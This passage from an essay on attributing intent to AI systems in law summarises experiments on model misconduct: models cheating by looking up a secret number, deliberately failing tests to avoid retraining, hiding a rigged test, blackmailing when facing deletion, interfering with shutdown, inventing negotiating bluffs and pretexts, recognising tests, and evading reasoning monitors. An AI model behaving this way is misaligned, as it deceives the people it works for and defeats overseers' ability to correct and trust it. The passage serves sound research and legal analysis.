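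The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the danger. An experimenter could separate the two by having the user name the danger without claiming to know anything about it. If the model still refused, the guarantee would not be what changed its response. The same problem is likely to arise often with language models, because the easiest way to guarantee an outcome is to mention it, and mentioning it gives the model new information.

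### Thermostats and defeat devices

Suppose a thermostat switches on the heating whenever a room falls below 20°C. If we guarantee by some other means that the room will stay at 20°C, the thermostat leaves the heating off. This change in behavior means that it behaviorally intended to keep the room warm.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may attribute intent to anything that adapts to an intervention. They reply that attributing intent becomes more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. Intention is then a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of change the system can handle. A thermostat will keep calling for heat after someone disconnects the radiator, whereas a cold person would look for a sweater. One successful test therefore proves very little. A system that drops a method when it stops working, finds another, and stops once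 it has the result is much more like a person with a purpose. Gervais and Nay treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, so for them this kind of evidence might be enough without any claim about a mind.

The definition can also exclude a system whose behavior looks purposeful. Volkswagen's defeat device was clearly meant to get a car approved. If regulators had promised to approve the car whatever it emitted, the software would still have checked the steering wheel and cleaned the exhaust in the laboratory, because nothing in it responded to whether the car would be approved. By the behavioral definition, the software did not intend to get the car approved, but the engineers did, because they would have had no reason to write it if approval had been guaranteed.

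## Experiments on why AI systems act as they do

Ward and colleagues showed only single exchanges with GPT-4. Other researchers have since put AI agents through the same task dozens or hundreds of times, changing one feature of it and counting the outcomes.

### Fifty trials and no change of goal

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents show the kinds of behavior from which courts infer intent. In the first, they told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then introduced failures. These were a missing component, a file the agent lacked permission to change, a connection already in use by another program, and a settings file that became corrupted halfway through. They ran 50 trials and randomly varied the order and severity of the failures.

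The agent rarely repeated a command that had just failed. It tried something else, and sometimes started again in another programming language. In some trials it gave up, but it never replaced the assigned goal with an easier one. It finished most often when all four failures occurred at once, apparently because small repairs couldn't work and it had to find a new design. Some trials ended with complete code that would have run without the failures. Gervais and Nay compare these to criminal attempts, where a person may have intended a crime that circumstances made impossible.

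In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software license. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the seller's agent had instructions to maximize revenue and protect the company's intellectual property. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement. The agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions, though nobody had told them to bluff.

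Criminal courts treat persistence as a sign of purpose, and these results rule out an agent that only follows a fixed list of steps. But an agent can normally read its instructions throughout a task, so one that simply does what they say would also keep the same goal.

A better test would achieve the goal for the agent and see whether it stops trying, as the definition of behavioral intention requires. Suppose the agent finds, halfway through its work, that a colleague has already installed a server that does everything required. An agent trying to get a working server has no reason to continue. An agent trying to obey the word "build" might finish anyway, and so might one merely continuing the pattern of its earlier steps. All three would have kept going through the failures, so persistence doesn't distinguish them.

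The invented budgets raise the same difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just as much when the owner is plainly skeptical, that suggests a learned habit. A language model has learned from many texts in which buyers claim to have a small budget, so its bluff might be a habit too. An experimenter could test this by guaranteeing the buyer's agent the lowest price in advance and seeing whether it still claims to be short of money.

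Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of behavior under controlled conditions. They also had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, build and run the experiments and initially evaluate the results, with little human guidance.

### Cheating when honest work is enough

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz came closer to securing the goal. They gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program directed the model higher or lower, but the direction was wrong 30% of the time. The model could also discover where the number was stored and look it up, which it did in 76.8% of runs.

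The game was nearly impossible to win reliably and honestly. Picking one number out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, and when answers are wrong 30% of the time, each one supplies about 0.12 bits, so the model would need around 84 answers. If the answers were always right, the model could find the number well within 15 guesses by halving the range each time.

Singh and Kroiz made the answers more reliable, and the cheating became less common. When every answer was right, so that honest play was sure to succeed, the model cheated in 8.1% of runs. Most of the cheating therefore depended on the risk of failing without it. A model that looked up the number from habit would have done so about as often in the easy game. (The remaining 8.1% may be a habit of this kind, or harmless browsing through files.)

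This is good evidence that cheating was a means to a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the model recognized it as cheating. When Singh and Kroiz asked the model afterwards whether looking up the number had been legitimate, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they asked about somebody else doing the same thing. This suggests that the model could tell the method was illegitimate, at least when it was judging someone else.

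An experimenter can also strengthen or weaken a reason instead of removing it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model, a series of choices between doing harm and losing a goal. They had separately asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A weighted sum of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in choices held back for testing. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal at stake was more important. Confusion would not easily explain this pattern, though the model gave one-word answers to stated dilemmas rather than acting in a realistic setting.

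### Model forensics

When an agent does something alarming, its developer needs to know whether it was confused or knowingly worked against its instructions. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Model Incrimination*, propose a method for finding out, which they also call model forensics. An accompanying post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. In law, this would be a test of knowledge rather than purpose, and Kagan's getaway driver would fail it.

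In this method, investigators first read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then change the task so that the model should behave differently depending on which explanation is right. Nobody can check the answer against the model's true motive, so investigators look for agreement between experiments that could go wrong in different ways. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues practiced on six staged tasks in which models behave badly. In their earlier post, Singh and Kroiz report detailed results for four tasks, including the one with the secret number.

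| Behavior | Model | Original rate | Rate after a change to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the secret number | Kimi K2 Thinking | 76.8% | 8.1% when honest play was sure to succeed |
| Warning investors about a client | Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 35% without the ethically troubling content |
| Concealing that someone had rigged a test | DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 7.4% when an employee, not an earlier copy of the model, had rigged it |
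| Deliberately failing a math test | DeepSeek R1 | 60.5% | 4.2% when the user's wishes were clear |
| Deliberately failing a math test | OpenAI's o3 | 31.6% | 0% when the user's wishes were clear |

In the investor task, the model had to improve a company's pitch for funding. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to track an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 often added a warning to the email. Removing the ethically troubling content had about three times as much effect as any other single change.

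Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden seemed to make no real difference: the warning rate went from 65% to 59%. But after Singh and Kroiz removed several other reasons for a warning, including a hint that the pitch was misleading, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who changes only one thing at a time can miss a reason that matters, as with the employee who was both pregnant and late.

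In the rigged test, DeepSeek R1, from another Chinese company, found a note in which an earlier copy of itself explained that it had made a test too easy, to keep the model from being used in weapons. Asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 often said no. If concern about weapons were the reason, it should hardly have mattered who had rigged the test. But when the note came from an employee instead, R1's rate of concealment fell to about a sixth of its earlier level, while other models' rates at most halved. Greater trust in its own copy was not the explanation, because R1 expressed doubt about the note about equally often in both versions. Singh and Kroiz tentatively conclude that R1 was being consistent with what it took to be its own earlier conduct.

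In the math test, a document stated that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would be trained to lose the skill instead of being deployed. R1's deliberate failures looked like self-protection, but its written reasoning was full of confusion about what the user wanted, and it sometimes read the document as an instruction to do badly. Singh and Kroiz therefore moved the threat into a log of deleted text. The threat still applied, but the model could see that the user had not meant to show it. A model protecting itself would still have had a reason to fail, but one trying to please the user would not. After this and similar changes, the deliberate failures almost disappeared.

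The same changes stopped the failures in o3. But Singh and Kroiz are less confident in o3's case that confusion had caused the failures, because they could not read the model's full reasoning.

Another investigation tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking knew it was disobeying. The model had to set up an automatic check on some code and save its work, but many existing errors in the code blocked the save. In 13% of runs, it disobeyed its instructions by working around the errors instead of fixing them. It did so less often when there were fewer errors, which is consistent with avoiding effort. When the researchers asked it what someone else should do, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so it had not simply misunderstood the job.

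They then let the model choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. A model with something to hide should have preferred a narrow review after taking the shortcut, but the researchers never saw this preference. Courts often treat concealment as evidence of a guilty mind, but the absence of concealment is much weaker evidence of innocence. The model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong.

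### Prompts that make misconduct disappear

Someone who tries enough changes to a prompt can probably find one that stops any given misconduct by an AI system. The change may suppress a motive that was there all along, just as a shoplifter who puts the goods back when a guard tells him to has still tried to steal them.

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of math problems. Google DeepMind researchers blamed ambiguous instructions, because all the models they tested complied once the prompt gave shutdown priority. Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models were acting from a drive to survive rather than a drive to complete tasks, and that the clarified instruction had not stopped the interference in every model.

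The math test shows how much the result can depend on wording. Singh and Kroiz first added a sentence telling R1 that they wanted an accurate picture of its best performance, but R1 still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs. If they had stopped there, they might have blamed self-preservation. They tried again because R1's reasoning acknowledged the new sentence but gave priority to the document's threat. That was a sensible reason to continue, but a skeptic could say that they searched until they found the innocent explanation. Researchers can partly meet this objection by reporting every change they tried and predicting each result in advance.

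Experimental changes are most convincing when they do not tell the model how to behave. The experimenters made honest play more reliable for Kimi K2 Thinking, without telling it to stop looking up the secret number, and the cheating mostly stopped. Clarifying the user's wishes gives weaker evidence, because a model might have a slight tendency to protect itself that gives way to any clear instruction. If the behavior stops after the clarification, any such tendency is at least not strong enough to override the user.

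Prompts can also create misconduct, as government agents can in entrapment cases. In one test, an agent facing deletion has a chance to blackmail someone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a follow-up in which researchers deleted an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, blackmailed someone in 18% of runs instead of 86%. The 18% rate better measures what the model would do given only the opportunity. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behavior in its original blackmail tests.

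### The same résumé under different names

A matched-pair test checks only whether one trait changes a decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models from several companies whether to interview job applicants, using the same résumés under names that suggested different races and sexes. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had seemed to work in simpler tests, did not reliably close the gap.

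Because only the name changed, it was a but-for cause of some of these decisions. The evidence about each decision-maker is also better than in the 2004 résumé study, because an experimenter can test the same model on the same vacancy repeatedly. But several reasons could produce this effect. Training might have taught the models to favor groups that employers have often excluded, or to overcorrect for bias to avoid the appearance of it.

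Karvonen and Marks also found internal signals that tracked race and sex in the models whose workings they could inspect. When they neutralized those signals, the gaps shrank to less than 2.5%. This suggests that race and sex, rather than some accident in how a model handles an unusual name, affected the decisions.

This evidence still does not show that any model was *aiming* to interview more Black applicants. To test for that, an experimenter could tell the model that the shortlist already includes plenty of Black applicants and see whether the preference disappears. A discrimination claim may not require proof of such an aim, since under *Bostock* it is enough that the applicant's race or sex changed the outcome.

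### What a misalignment rate measures

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 5 runs out of 100. We might conclude that it refused in the other 95. But perhaps it refused in only 5, and the other 90 ended before it discovered that it had a choice. In that case it chose harm half the time. Jaipersaud and Creager express this as a product:

**rate of harm = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful**

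In the simulated workplaces, low rates of harm came mostly from runs that never reached a decision. A low rate may therefore be weak evidence of what the agent would do once it understood the situation.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examined studies of emergent misalignment in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Researchers usually have a second language model score each answer, and they count answers beyond some threshold as misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues varied the scoring model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted, the misalignment rate for the same set of answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

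Researchers trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics and scored 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. If another study found a similar rate after training a model on harmful material, the harmful content might not be the cause, because any unusual training might have a similar effect.

Gupta and colleagues want this research to claim only what its evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of evidence: what a model does, what consequences follow, and why the model does it. Researchers who write about intent need the third kind, which requires intervening and testing rival explanations. Gupta and colleagues think many papers offer only the first. They also warn that a word like "deception" carries assumptions about motive, so each study should define it by something observable. For example, a study could count false statements that increase a model's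 reward when the model has access to the correct information.

One reply is that talking about an AI system's goals is justified because it helps predict the system's behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many situations, a definition that does not require a humanlike mind. Gervais and Nay similarly argue that describing a complex system by its goals is often the only practical way to predict what it will do. Gupta and colleagues partly agree, allowing that goal-directed behavior may not be uniquely human.

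Attributing a goal to a model is convincing when the goal predicts something new. The hypothesis that Kimi K2 Thinking was avoiding effort predicted that it would take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. But sometimes no simple description works. In the rigged-test task, whether another DeepSeek model, v3.2, was more willing to cover for an earlier copy of itself or for an employee depended on the reason. Singh and Kroiz would not trust themselves to predict how it would respond to a new combination. An expert who told a court that v3.2 "wanted" something would add little to a list of what it had done.

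### Models that recognize a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behavior in the test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, and any of these experiments could mislead as Volkswagen's laboratory results did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, noted that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

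Singh and Kroiz distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that also works out what the test measures. Only the second has a clear way to adjust its behavior to suit the examiners. In fewer than 10% of runs of the investor task, Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test, and it warned investors about equally often in those runs and the others. This is some evidence that suspecting a test didn't affect how often it gave warnings, but the researchers could count only the runs in which the model stated its suspicion.

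AI models can also behave worse when they recognize a test. Researchers have found that some of Google's Gemini models identify the misconduct a test is designed to detect and then deliberately commit it, or treat the setting as a puzzle that calls for an unconventional solution. Bad behavior in a test may therefore overstate the danger outside it.

It is hard to remove the signs of a test without introducing another influence on the model's behavior. When Singh and Kroiz presented the secret-number task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning also referred more often to puzzles with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The drop may therefore understate how much the original framing mattered.

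The best check is to compare tests with ordinary use. For an AI agent, this means rerunning a real incident with changes. Investigators can do that only if someone has saved the agent's messages and the state of its files, and even then they may not be able to recreate the outside services it was using.

### When the written reasoning is unreliable

Model forensics starts from the model's written reasoning, which seems to provide a record of the defendant's thoughts, something courts never have. The reasoning sometimes affects the behavior. In the rigged-test task, Singh and Kroiz had R1 rewrite its reasoning whenever it mentioned the earlier copy of itself, and concealment fell from 46.9% to 33%. Those sentences were therefore part of the cause, but most of the concealment remained without them.

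A model's explanations may also misstate how much each reason mattered. In the investor task, Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5 to justify its changes to the email. When it warned investors, it mentioned protecting them every time and legal compliance 97% of the time, but ethical concerns only 84% of the time. Yet removing the ethically troubling content had by far the largest effect on its behavior. When they made the model rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, so its answer also depended on how they asked.

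Other influences may leave no trace in a model's written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer an applicant's race from details such as their college, and favor some applicants as a result, with no sign of this in the reasoning. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have cleared the models. Models may also learn to write reasoning that avoids raising a reader's suspicion. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on written reasoning sound for the models of 2025 but doubt they will be a complete solution for later models.

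*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers planted the agents' real reason for acting, and so knew what it was. In a simulated company, AI agents assigned work on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told a colleague in confidence that they would not work with Bob, who had harassed them, but one of them had to. Another agent chaired the discussion and kept asking for concrete reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true but minor consideration as the real one, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone.

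In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that the claim was not false. A prosecutor could quote the acknowledgment to show that the agent knew the truth, but the defense could quote the conclusion in reply. Taraz and colleagues therefore define deception by behavior and treat the reasoning only as supporting evidence.

They also created a way to expose an excuse without reading the agent's reasoning. In one version of the test, a colleague asked Alice's agent for a meeting at the same time as Bob's first meeting, giving the agent an acceptable reason to avoid Bob. In control runs where Alice had no objection to Bob, agents treated the colleague's request as optional and did not cite it. If an agent cites the request only when Alice wants to avoid Bob, the request is probably a pretext.

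## Should the law ascribe intent to an AI system?

Suppose a café tells an AI agent to buy coffee beans as cheaply as it can. The agent tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. No rival has, but the supplier believes the agent and gives the café a discount. Nobody at the café knew about the lie or asked for one. (The agents in Gervais and Nay's negotiations invented budget limits in much the same way.)

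Experimenters then rerun the negotiation many times. The agent invents a rival when this might lower the price, but not when the supplier has already promised its lowest price. This is good evidence that the agent lied to get a discount. Legal scholars disagree about whether a court should also conclude that the agent *intended* to deceive the supplier. The answer depends on the court's purpose, because courts use intent to decide whom an act binds, to deter people and to grade blame.

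### Whom the deal binds

American statutes recognize contracts made by "electronic agents", even when no person reviews the deal. Gervais and Nay explain that a café supplies the necessary intent when it chooses to use such an agent for buying. A café that gives a broad instruction also takes the risk that the agent will follow it in a surprising way, just as the café would with a human buyer.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a Roman rule of this kind. Slaves had no legal personhood, but a master could give a slave a fund to trade with. If the master had ordered a transaction, creditors could recover the whole debt from him. Otherwise they could recover only up to the value of the fund. The master's liability depended on what he had authorized, so nobody had to ask what the slave intended.

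The lie about the rival doesn't change much here either. In American contract law, a party can usually cancel a contract if a false statement about something important persuaded them to sign it, even if the other side made it innocently. To get damages for fraud, the supplier generally must also prove that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If a human buyer had told the lie, the café would normally have to pay, because employers are liable for frauds that employees commit as part of the job, but if an AI agent told it, the café can argue that nobody committed a fraud.

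### Closing the gap

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent this kind of escape. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many legal rules make liability depend on what the actor intended.
2. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do.
3. Under those rules, a business could therefore avoid liability by using a program instead of an employee.
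4. Nobody should be able to reduce their legal duties in this way.
5. So courts should hold the people and companies behind AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

They would also presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

The law already holds people to objective standards in many fields, including negligence and contract. Other rules depend on what a person actually thought, and Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reasons for those rules are to protect human liberty and to avoid discouraging innocent conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must prove that the defendant had some understanding that his words were threatening. Otherwise, people who were unsure whether their words counted as threats might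 say nothing. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of prosecution.

Although a program cannot fear liability, its developer can. A newspaper that falsely reports that a senator was convicted of a crime is liable only if it knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a developer whose chatbot made the same statement could be liable for mere negligence. The developer might then make the chatbot refuse all questions about politicians' crimes. Ayres and Balkin reply that the public's interest in hearing speech does not excuse malicious human speakers either. But the current rule does protect negligent human speakers, which benefits their audiences.

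The presumption about consequences is like the one the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Sandstrom*, where it might have led jurors to convict a man without proof of intent. Applying it to a program is not unjust, because a program cannot go to prison, but it would be unjust to treat the presumed intent as the developer's own and convict the developer. The presumption is also useless for grading blame, because it would apply equally to computers driving the cars of Justice Kagan's getaway driver and the man who hated his neighbor.

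Gervais and Nay start from the law's existing fictions instead:

1. Courts already attribute intent to companies, and to people who claim they signed a contract as a joke, without finding a matching mental state.
2. They do this when it serves a legal purpose, such as protecting someone who relied on a promise.
3. Treating some AI conduct as intentional would serve similar purposes, because otherwise everyone involved can blame the system's autonomy.
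4. So courts should sometimes treat AI conduct as intentional, and attribute it to the people and companies who are responsible for the system.

On this view, the agent's lie could count as the café's lie in a claim for damages. The agent would not become a legal person, and the decision would not apply in a criminal trial. For crimes, Gervais and Nay reject machine guilt and ask whether a person consciously took an unjustifiable risk by releasing the system.

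One proposal lists five factors for courts to consider: the system's autonomy, its persistence toward a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, its opacity, and the risk of the setting. Only autonomy and persistence describe purposeful conduct. Opacity may be a good reason to make a company explain its system, or to lower the standard of proof when it can't. But opacity is not evidence of an aim, because an opaque system may fail at random. If a court counted opacity toward intent, it would shift the burden of proof without admitting it.

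The two proposals could lead to different results for the café. If it had carefully chosen and tested its agent, it would have a defense under a standard of reasonable care, but it would still have to pay under Gervais and Nay's approach. The stricter result seems right for business fraud, because an employer can't escape liability for a lying salesman by showing that it trained him well. Ayres and Balkin's own principle that using a program should not reduce anyone's duties also supports this result.

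### Looking through the system

Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI system's behavior only as evidence of human fault. They reason that people's choices shape how the system behaves, so its behavior can reveal something about those choices. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the care people took. The court would then map the causal links between the system, its developer, its deployer and its user.

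In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. If the system had no check against copying, that is evidence that the developer was careless. But the system's determined copying is weak evidence of the intent of the user, who only wanted a report. It may not show what the developer wanted either, as in Bathaee's hypothetical, where a trading system learns to manipulate the market without its designer's knowledge. "Proxy" is a risky word for this evidence because it suggests that the system's goal can stand in for a person's.

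Soh, in *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, thinks that describing AI systems in terms of goals and autonomy is itself harmful. He relies on a psychological finding that people tend to attribute others' behavior to their character and overlook their circumstances. If a student fails a test, we may call her lazy without asking whether the test was fair. AI systems encourage this mistake because developers build them to act like humans. Yet a system's behavior depends on its training data, its code and the setting in which it runs, all of which people control. Soh concludes that courts should focus on those people.

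How judges described the software seems to have mattered in some cases. When search engines produced defamatory results, judges who ruled for the company tended to stress that web-crawling "robots" had done everything, while those who thought the company could be liable stressed that the software was working as its designers intended. An inventor who asked courts in several countries to recognize his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on a patent had written that it "thinks like a person". But according to Soh, the judges who refused mostly ignored such claims and focused on the wording of the patent statutes.

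His advice to look for the people behind a system is sound, but it doesn't follow that the system has no aims. Upbringing and circumstances shape people too, and they still act for purposes. The experiments in the previous section can also be described without reference to character. A court can say that Kimi K2 Thinking usually looks up the secret number when honest play may fail, and rarely when honest play is sure to succeed, without calling the model a cheat.

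Soh worries that treating AI as autonomous lets people escape responsibility, while Gervais and Nay worry that treating its behavior as legally meaningless does the same. Both dangers are real, and both arise when courts examine only the system and not the people responsible for it.

### Punishing the system

In 2015, Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper. Its creators gave it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace and had the purchases delivered to an art gallery. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and everything except the drugs.

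In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) imagine a program designed to buy necessities for college dormitories that learns from its users to buy Ecstasy, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen. They use the term "Hard AI Crime" for cases where a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They ask whether punishing the machine would do any good, whether it would be consistent with the principles of criminal law, and whether there is a better alternative.

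One possible benefit of ascribing intent to an AI system is deterrence. Abbott and Sarch doubted that the AI of 2019 would respond to punishment, but thought that destroying a profitable system could make its owner and other developers more careful. Some newer models do respond to threats, but not always usefully, as in the blackmail test described earlier, where an agent facing deletion sometimes blackmailed someone. A developer can also change a model's behavior by retraining it, without going to court.

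A conviction might also benefit victims by giving them some satisfaction and publicly affirming that someone had wronged them. Abbott and Sarch are wary of this argument, because a punishment can be popular and still be unjust. Convicting a machine might also encourage people to see it as a responsible member of society, and a system with enough legal personhood to stand trial might gradually acquire rights.

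They conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because more modest reforms could provide most of the benefits. Legislatures could make it a crime to use AI maliciously or recklessly, or to fail to test and monitor it responsibly. Legislatures could also assign each system a "Responsible Person", normally the manufacturer or supplier if the system is a commercial product. That person would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly failing to supervise the system.

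This doesn't entirely solve the problem Abbott and Sarch began with. If the Responsible Person neglected a duty, somebody was at fault after all. If he did everything required of him, convicting him would punish an innocent man, which they have serious reservations about. It is better for some harms to lead to compensation but no conviction, as many accidents do now.

### Responding to reasons

Abbott and Sarch still think a court could coherently find an AI system guilty. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, they suggest that a self-driving car has the purpose of hitting a pedestrian if it watches for ways to make a collision more likely and adjusts its driving accordingly. This test resembles the behavioral tests of intention, and a wolf hunting a sheep would pass it. The wolf follows when the sheep turns, tries another route when a fence stops it, and stops hunting once it has eaten.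 We can say that the wolf is trying to catch the sheep, but nobody would prosecute it.

A wolf hunting a sheep responds to outcomes, but not to the fact that the sheep belongs to someone. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for what they do only if the process that leads to their actions responds to reasons. They set a fairly high standard for *recognizing* reasons. A person must recognize them in an understandable pattern, so someone who sees a one-year prison sentence as a reason not to smuggle drugs should see a ten-year sentence as a reason too. Some of the reasons must also be moral ones. The standard for *acting* on reasons is lower. The same process need only lead the person to act differently in at least one situation where there is good reason to.

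Insanity law has used a similar hypothetical. Some American courts have excused defendants who could not resist an impulse to commit a crime. To test whether a defendant could resist, lawyers ask whether he would have committed the crime with a policeman at his elbow. If he would have waited until the policeman left, he was able to resist the impulse.

We could run the policeman test on the café's agent by telling it that a monitor reads every message. If it then stops inventing rivals, it was able to negotiate without lying. But that ability does not make it responsible. Volkswagen's defeat device would pass the test, since it kept the exhaust clean whenever it detected an official inspection, yet nobody blames the software. The philosopher Alfred Mele raised a related objection to Fischer and Ravizza, using the example of a man so afraid of open spaces that he would leave his house only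 if it were on fire. The man can respond to one extreme reason, but this hardly shows that he is free to go out on an ordinary day.

To test whether the law influences the agent, an experimenter has to separate illegality from the risk of getting caught. The experimenter could tell one group of agents that false claims about rival offers are illegal in this market and another that both sides have agreed to allow bluffing, while keeping the possible discount and the chance of detection the same. If only the first group stopped lying, the rule would seem to matter to them. But they might also take any mention of the law as a hint about what the café wants, so the experiment would need a control for that. *Law-Following AI*, a proposal for agents that obey human laws, notes that the legal system now aims its commands, "at bottom", only at human beings.

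Abbott and Sarch's own account of guilt also requires more than a purpose. They describe criminal culpability as showing insufficient regard for interests the law protects. A company shows it by continuing to make a product after learning that waste from its factory is leaking into a town's drinking water. An AI system might show it if it could take people's interests and legal requirements into account but acted as if they didn't matter.

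Current language models come closer to this than a wolf does. They can explain what a law forbids, and in Jaipersaud and Creager's dilemmas a model's choices depended on both the severity of the harm and the importance of its goal. But Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind a choice be the person's *own*, which involves seeing oneself as a fair target for blame. It is hard to say whether a model owns its process in this sense when its developer can retrain it and its deployer can reverse its behavior with one line in a prompt. It is also unclear whether that line changes the process or only gives it new information. Until someone can answer these questions, responsiveness to outcomes is enough to say that an agent acted for a purpose, but not to blame it.

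### Companies have people to question

Companies have no minds either, but courts convict them. Abbott and Sarch note that courts can attribute an employee's state of mind to a company. Courts could attribute a developer's state of mind to an AI system in the same way, but prosecutors can usually charge a developer who had a guilty state of mind. In a Hard AI Crime, no person had a guilty state of mind, so courts would have nothing to attribute to the system.

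Companies also differ from AI systems in a more practical way, because they have assets. A company can pay a fine, which gives its shareholders a reason to replace its managers. An AI system normally owns nothing. A legislature could require each system to have its own fund, but the money would come from its owner or developer, and a court could order them to pay directly.

Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that legal systems have granted personhood to nonhuman things, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. Each has acted through human officeholders, whom a court can question, prosecute and replace. She argues that AI agents reverse this arrangement because they can act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person is responsible for them.

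Combining the two forms could make matters worse. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several American states already allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company could own property and be a defendant, but there might be nobody to question about its decisions.

It would also be hard to say which AI system had committed the crime. A company has a name and a registration, but the café's agent may be one of thousands running on the same model, each with different instructions. Deleting the café's copy would leave the model unchanged, while deleting the model would affect thousands of customers whose agents had done nothing wrong.

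The café's agent is therefore more like one of a company's systems than like a company. To decide what Captain Cook College had done, the judges in *Productivity Partners* examined how its enrollment process worked, without considering whether the process itself was guilty.

### A finding is not a verdict

"The agent invents a rival offer when this may lower the price" is a finding about behavior that experiments can support, and it may be true even if the agent has no mind. "The agent is guilty of fraud" also implies that the agent should have acted differently and deserves punishment. Criminal courts separate purpose from guilt even for people. A man who kills his neighbor because of a delusion that God commanded it may have acted purposely, but a jury can still find him not guilty by reason of insanity.

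Several legal decisions need only the finding about how the system behaves. A judge can order the café to stop using the agent, or the developer to correct it, once there is good evidence of that behavior. A customer claiming that a product was defective can use the same experiments to show that the danger was foreseeable and that a different design would have avoided it. A discrimination claim against an employer may need only proof that an applicant's race changed the hiring model's decision. The supplier could recover its losses from the café if courts attributed an agent's lies to its principal, as they attribute an employee's lies to an employer. Courts would then need to find that the agent made false claims to get discounts when it had the correct information, without having to find that it deserved blame.

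Punishment requires more than this, and so do punitive damages, which courts award for especially blameworthy conduct. A prosecutor who charges the café's owner with fraud must prove what the owner knew or wanted. The agent's habit of lying is evidence of this only if the owner noticed it, chose it or deliberately avoided finding out about it.

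## Proving the intent of developers and deployers

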